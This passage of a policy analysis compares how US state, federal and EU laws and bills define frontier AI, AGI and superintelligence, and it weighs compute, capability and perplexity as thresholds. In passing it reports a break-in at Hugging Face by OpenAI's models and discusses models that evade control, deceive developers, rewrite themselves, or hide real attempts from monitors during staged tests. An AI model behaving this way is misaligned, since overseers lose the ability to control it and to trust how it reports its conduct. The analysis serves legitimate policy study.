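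The total compute spent on users' questions would mostly reflect a model's popularity, so counting it would not fix this. Lawmakers could instead require developers to test a model at the highest setting that customers or attackers could afford. Neither state's law specifies this, but a published framework that tested only a low setting would be easy to criticise. In the EU, providers must test models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, which should include a high setting. The Commission can also consider benchmark results when deciding whether to designate a smaller model.

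### Use inside the company

A developer may use its best model for months before selling it, or never sell it. This matters most for AI research, where a model can help build its successor while the public knows nothing about it.

The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before that point. The guidelines narrow this exemption by treating internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. A company that uses a model only to design its next one would say this is research, while the Commission could reply that the research is essential to the product. If the company later releases the model in the EU, its duty to assess systemic risk covers the model's whole life from the start of its main training run.

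California and New York deal with internal use more directly. They require a large developer's framework to cover it, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight, and they require the developer to send the state regular summaries of its assessments. These summaries are exempt from public records laws, and the developer doesn't have to publish its report on a model until it makes the model available to others. The state may therefore know about a risk long before the public does.

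The duty to report incidents covers only "critical safety incidents." An event like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models qualifies only if it has certain features, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even an alarming break-in would not have to be reported if it caused modest damage and involved no deception.

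### Keeping the line in the right place

A fixed compute threshold can end up covering ordinary models while missing highly capable ones. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of them presumably ordinary by then. If better methods also triple what each operation achieves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. The compute needed would fall below California's threshold within a year and below the EU's within three.

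The EU can respond fastest because the Commission can change the compute threshold or add benchmarks without amending the act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's AI office must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any changes it recommends. It can also write rules to implement the law and consider new reporting requirements, but the statute sets the 10^26 compute threshold and doesn't mention a power for the office to change it.

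Maldonado would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would keep up to date. This would be closer to the purpose of the laws and could cover both Helix and Pocket. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and a company that tested its model poorly could sincerely believe it was exempt. California has told its Department of Technology to consider whether a definition allows early decisions, is simple to apply and lets outsiders verify the result, and compute does better than capability on all three.

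Even compute can't be measured exactly. The EU accepts estimates within 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Still, this leaves much less room for dispute than whether Astra could break into "many" hardened systems or whether Anthropic had doubled the pace of research.

Lawmakers would do better to keep compute as the main test for general models and add narrow exceptions where it fails badly. One such exception is the EU's power to designate smaller models, which the states could copy to cover Pocket. To cover Helix, they could revive the 2023 order's separate compute threshold for biology models, probably at a lower level. Many harmless research models would cross that threshold, so the first requirement should be light, such as a short test for dangerous uses, and only models that fail should need a full safety framework.

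## Writing a law that names AGI or superintelligence

Regulators in California, New York and the EU don't have to decide whether a model is AGI, because their laws use compute tests. Congress has put "artificial general intelligence" into one statute, and two senators have proposed a definition of "artificial superintelligence". Whether a company may release a model doesn't yet depend on either term, but some bills now before Congress would let officials block a release.

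### A defense committee on undefined AGI

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), that would have created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to study AGI. The bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and excluded systems designed for specific tasks.

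The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, created a very similar committee but dropped the definition of AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The committee must write policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section does define "innovation ecosystem". DefenseScoop used a definition of AGI from IBM when it reported on the provision.

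The omission matters little, because the word "including" means the committee has to study very advanced systems whether or not they count as AGI, and no company's rights depend on whether they do. The Pentagon must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

The main risk is a confusing report, because forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the definition. Congress could have avoided this by telling the committee to state its own definition. The same instruction would suit a proposal in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) to add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military.

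### The Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. To count as "artificial superintelligence" under the bill, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
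- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

The second characteristic is almost the same as Rounds's definition of AGI. An AI only has to match people, so "superintelligence" in this bill means roughly an AGI that works alone and might rewrite itself. The bill's opening statement, which has no legal force, refers to human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains", a much higher standard than the definition's "most".

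The bill's penalties apply whether or not a system is superintelligent. Anyone who develops a system using more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence affects only the department's advice to Congress. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization".

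This division is sensible because a developer can work out whether it has passed 10^26 operations before it risks a fine, and the vaguer definition only guides research. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AGORA still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

### The three bills of 2026

The next round of federal bills refers less to AGI and would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills and mentions no definition of AGI or superintelligence in any of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

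| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | How it identifies models or dangers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Training compute and company spending (July version) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 | "Advanced" models, which independent organisations assess | Approval before release |
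| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety standards that the government sets | Tests inside companies, and possible limits on AI progress |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill defines a "frontier model" much as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). A company's other duties depend on its size. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the threshold for a "large" developer is $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and billions from investors needs no safety framework in California, but would need one under this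 bill once its AI spending reached that threshold.

Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, while the July version would have overridden some of them. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would in effect create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Trump administration already does much the same without a statute.

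Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft that followed would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not do so for 18 months.

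All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them, and could change the wording when they do.

### One uneven system under each wording

Suppose a company builds Solver, an AI system that is better than any human at mathematics and at breaking into computers. It can attack a network for a day without help, but it does acceptable work on only 20% of freelance projects. Whether a law that names AGI or superintelligence covers Solver depends on how the law deals with uneven abilities.

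| Wording | Where it appears | Is Solver covered? |
|---|---|---|
| "Most cognitive tasks" | Rounds's definition of AGI | Arguable |
| "Most domains or tasks", plus autonomy and self-modification | Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence | Probably not |
| "Virtually all domains" | Opening statement of the same bill | No |
| A list of dangers | Anthropic's draft bill | Only if serious harm is imminent |
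| An official's judgement | SAFE AI Act draft | If the Commerce Secretary finds it too dangerous |

Under Rounds's definition, the company would say that Solver can't match people at "most cognitive tasks" because it fails four projects in five. A critic could reply that the definition requires only the "potential" to do so, and that Solver might manage far more with better software around it. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition allows a similar argument because it covers an AI that someone could "easily" modify to qualify. It also offers a choice between "domains" and "tasks". Solver is superhuman in only two domains, but a lawyer could divide mathematics into thousands of tasks and claim that Solver beats people at most of the tasks on the list.

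Solver would probably still fall short of that definition, which requires all three characteristics. Its failures at freelance work suggest that it can't pursue broad objectives in unfamiliar settings. The third characteristic is much easier to meet, because nearly any model that writes good code could "potentially" alter itself. Requiring all three works like a minimum rule, so a system that was dangerous in one way could fall outside the definition because of an unrelated weakness.

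A ban that uses the phrase "virtually all domains" would exclude Solver and any other system with a few persistent gaps in its abilities. This wording would suit a legislature that feared only an AI able to replace people altogether, but it would be a poor way to prevent cyberattacks.

Anthropic's draft bill lists specific dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Solver's failures at freelance work would rightly be irrelevant. But the developer could argue that its safeguards made an attack unlikely, and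 so not "imminent", however skilled the model was.

It is also unclear where Solver's mathematics would fit on such a list. A mathematical discovery that weakened encryption could expose banks and governments, but it would not be a cyberattack until somebody used it. The danger is plausible. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency has urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

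An official with discretion could deal with Solver most sensibly, by restricting its hacking abilities and leaving the rest alone. But two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results, and the company would have trouble predicting which decision it would get.

### How precise the wording needs to be

A legislature can tolerate a vague definition in a law that orders a study. If the Pentagon's committee wrongly treats Solver as AGI, its members spend some time on the wrong system. A mistaken licensing decision could cost Solver's developer months of revenue, and a ban could make years of work worthless.

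A monitoring law can tolerate a loose definition nearly as well as a law that commissions a study. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop later models by themselves (Office of Rep. Whitesides). CAISI could start with a rough description of this ability and improve it as evidence came in. A ban on self-improvement could not start with a rough description. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would apply when a coding agent improves the software that trains a model, or when an agent runs experiments and picks the best results. Developers already do both, so a broad ban would outlaw ordinary work, but a narrow one might allow anything that a person had formally approved.

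In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Officials can't run months of tests during an emergency, so it would be reasonable for a law to allow a temporary order on weak evidence and require much better evidence to extend it.

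A definition that is harmless in one law can also be copied into a harsher one. In a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Aspen Digital found that legislators often reuse earlier wording with few or no changes, even for laws with different aims. If Congress later decided to ban superintelligence, the Hawley-Blumenthal definition would be an obvious one to copy. Its sponsors wrote it for a research programme, and its words "potentially" and "could plausibly" would cause far more trouble in a ban.

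The handbook also recommends asking whether a law needs to define AI at all. For example, one part of the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a hospital that lost its computers to Solver wouldn't have to prove that Solver was generally intelligent. Liability works well for damage that a company can pay for, but much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue.

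### The constitutional objection to vague laws

A developer facing a ban on AGI could challenge it in court. The US Constitution guarantees due process, so judges can strike down a law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids or that lets officials enforce it however they like.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court found an Oklahoma wage law too vague. The law made it a crime for contractors on state projects to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Workers in the same area earned different amounts, and the law didn't specify which rate applied or how far a locality extended. A ban on AI that matches humans "across most domains" has similar gaps, because it doesn't specify which humans set the standard or where one domain ends and another begins.

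A company could also unknowingly break a ban on *developing* such a system, because it may learn what a model can do only after training it. A ban on release would be fairer, but it wouldn't cover use inside the company, so legislators would do better to require tests at fixed points during training.

Courts are more lenient about vague wording in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that businesses can study the rules and ask officials to clarify them, and that civil penalties do less harm than criminal ones. A licensing law for advanced models would therefore be easier to defend than a criminal ban. Developers might seek a stricter test by arguing that the law restricts speech, since their models produce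 text.

The usual reply to the vagueness objection is that an agency can fill in the details. For example, a statute could require a licence for "superintelligence" and leave CAISI to choose the tests, comparison group and pass mark. Aspen Digital concludes that legislators can no longer leave important definitions to agencies, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes.

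*Loper Bright* still lets Congress expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A judge would decide what "superintelligence" meant if a statute merely used the word, but if the statute told CAISI to define it by regulation, the judge would mainly check whether CAISI had stayed within the limits Congress set. Congress would have to give CAISI some guiding principle, and under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it must be clear when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance. The SAFE AI Act draft explicitly mentions limits on the growth of capabilities, which probably helps it meet these requirements.

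Hawley and Blumenthal's bill puts much tighter limits on changing the definition of the term that triggers its duties. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system" to replace the compute test, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution. This leaves the decision to elected politicians. However, the process is about as slow as amending the law, so it wouldn't help much if a dangerous model appeared below the compute threshold.

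As a workable compromise, the statute would list the dangers and the principles for choosing tests, and the agency would update the tests and pass marks. Developers should also be able to ask for a binding ruling before an expensive training run. Solver's company could then find out in advance whether a given score on hacking tests would require a licence, and it would have a much weaker argument that the law is vague.

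### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies themselves agree on limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

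*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal has no figure for the first threshold, no inspector and no penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is true of the proposal as it stands, although its second principle could restrain companies if they agreed on a threshold and on someone to enforce it.

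OpenAI has at least suggested a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and P(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for all the tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

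overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column, which assumes natural logarithms, converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
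| Range where OpenAI expects more transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute: it also reflects improvements in training methods. Cotra supports perplexity as a natural measure to track and limit, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

Mowshowitz welcomes the figures but objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without changing its score. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same despite nearly three years of progress between them, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed GPT-5.2. A company that reached the limit could also stop pretraining and spend its money on the later stages.

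Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the models score 0.90 and 1.00. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, provided everyone used the same text.

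Outsiders can't currently repeat OpenAI's test because the company measured its scores on its own internal source code, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. A model's skill at predicting one company's code may also be a poor guide to its knowledge of viruses. A legal limit would reverse the usual incentive, since a company close to the threshold would want its model to look worse. An outside body would therefore need to keep the test text secret and run the test itself.

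Perplexity's most basic weakness as a limit is that it doesn't compare AI with people. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score ranks a person against other people. Language models have long predicted the next token better than humans do, even models that were worse at nearly everything else. Nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at 0.70, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

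A limit "relative to people" would need data on how well named groups, such as professional security researchers, perform in each domain that matters. It would also need a rule for combining results across domains. A limit on the average over many domains could permit Solver, while a limit on each domain separately would stop it. Separate limits are safer for hacking, but in mathematics they would block useful discoveries for little gain in safety.

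Even then, ordinary test scores can't show how far a system exceeds people once it gets everything right. Completion time might be a better measure. If ten experts need 30 days for an attack that Solver completes in 12 hours, Solver is 60 times as fast as the team. But this ratio can't be calculated for tasks that no human team can finish, which may be the tasks that matter most.

OpenAI's suggestion for the first threshold avoids some of this difficulty. The threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Testers could estimate this by having a model attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors catch. If they caught 95 out of 100, a company could decide whether that rate was acceptable for the model's work. The test would still overstate how well the monitors work if the model hid its real attempts better than the staged ones.

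The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI order companies to stay within such limits, but CAISI would still have to choose a measure of growth. If it averaged 20 test scores, and Solver's hacking score rose by 50 points in a year while the other 19 stayed the same, the average would rise by only 2.5 points. The draft also allows limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", such as computing power, which CAISI would probably find much easier to enforce.
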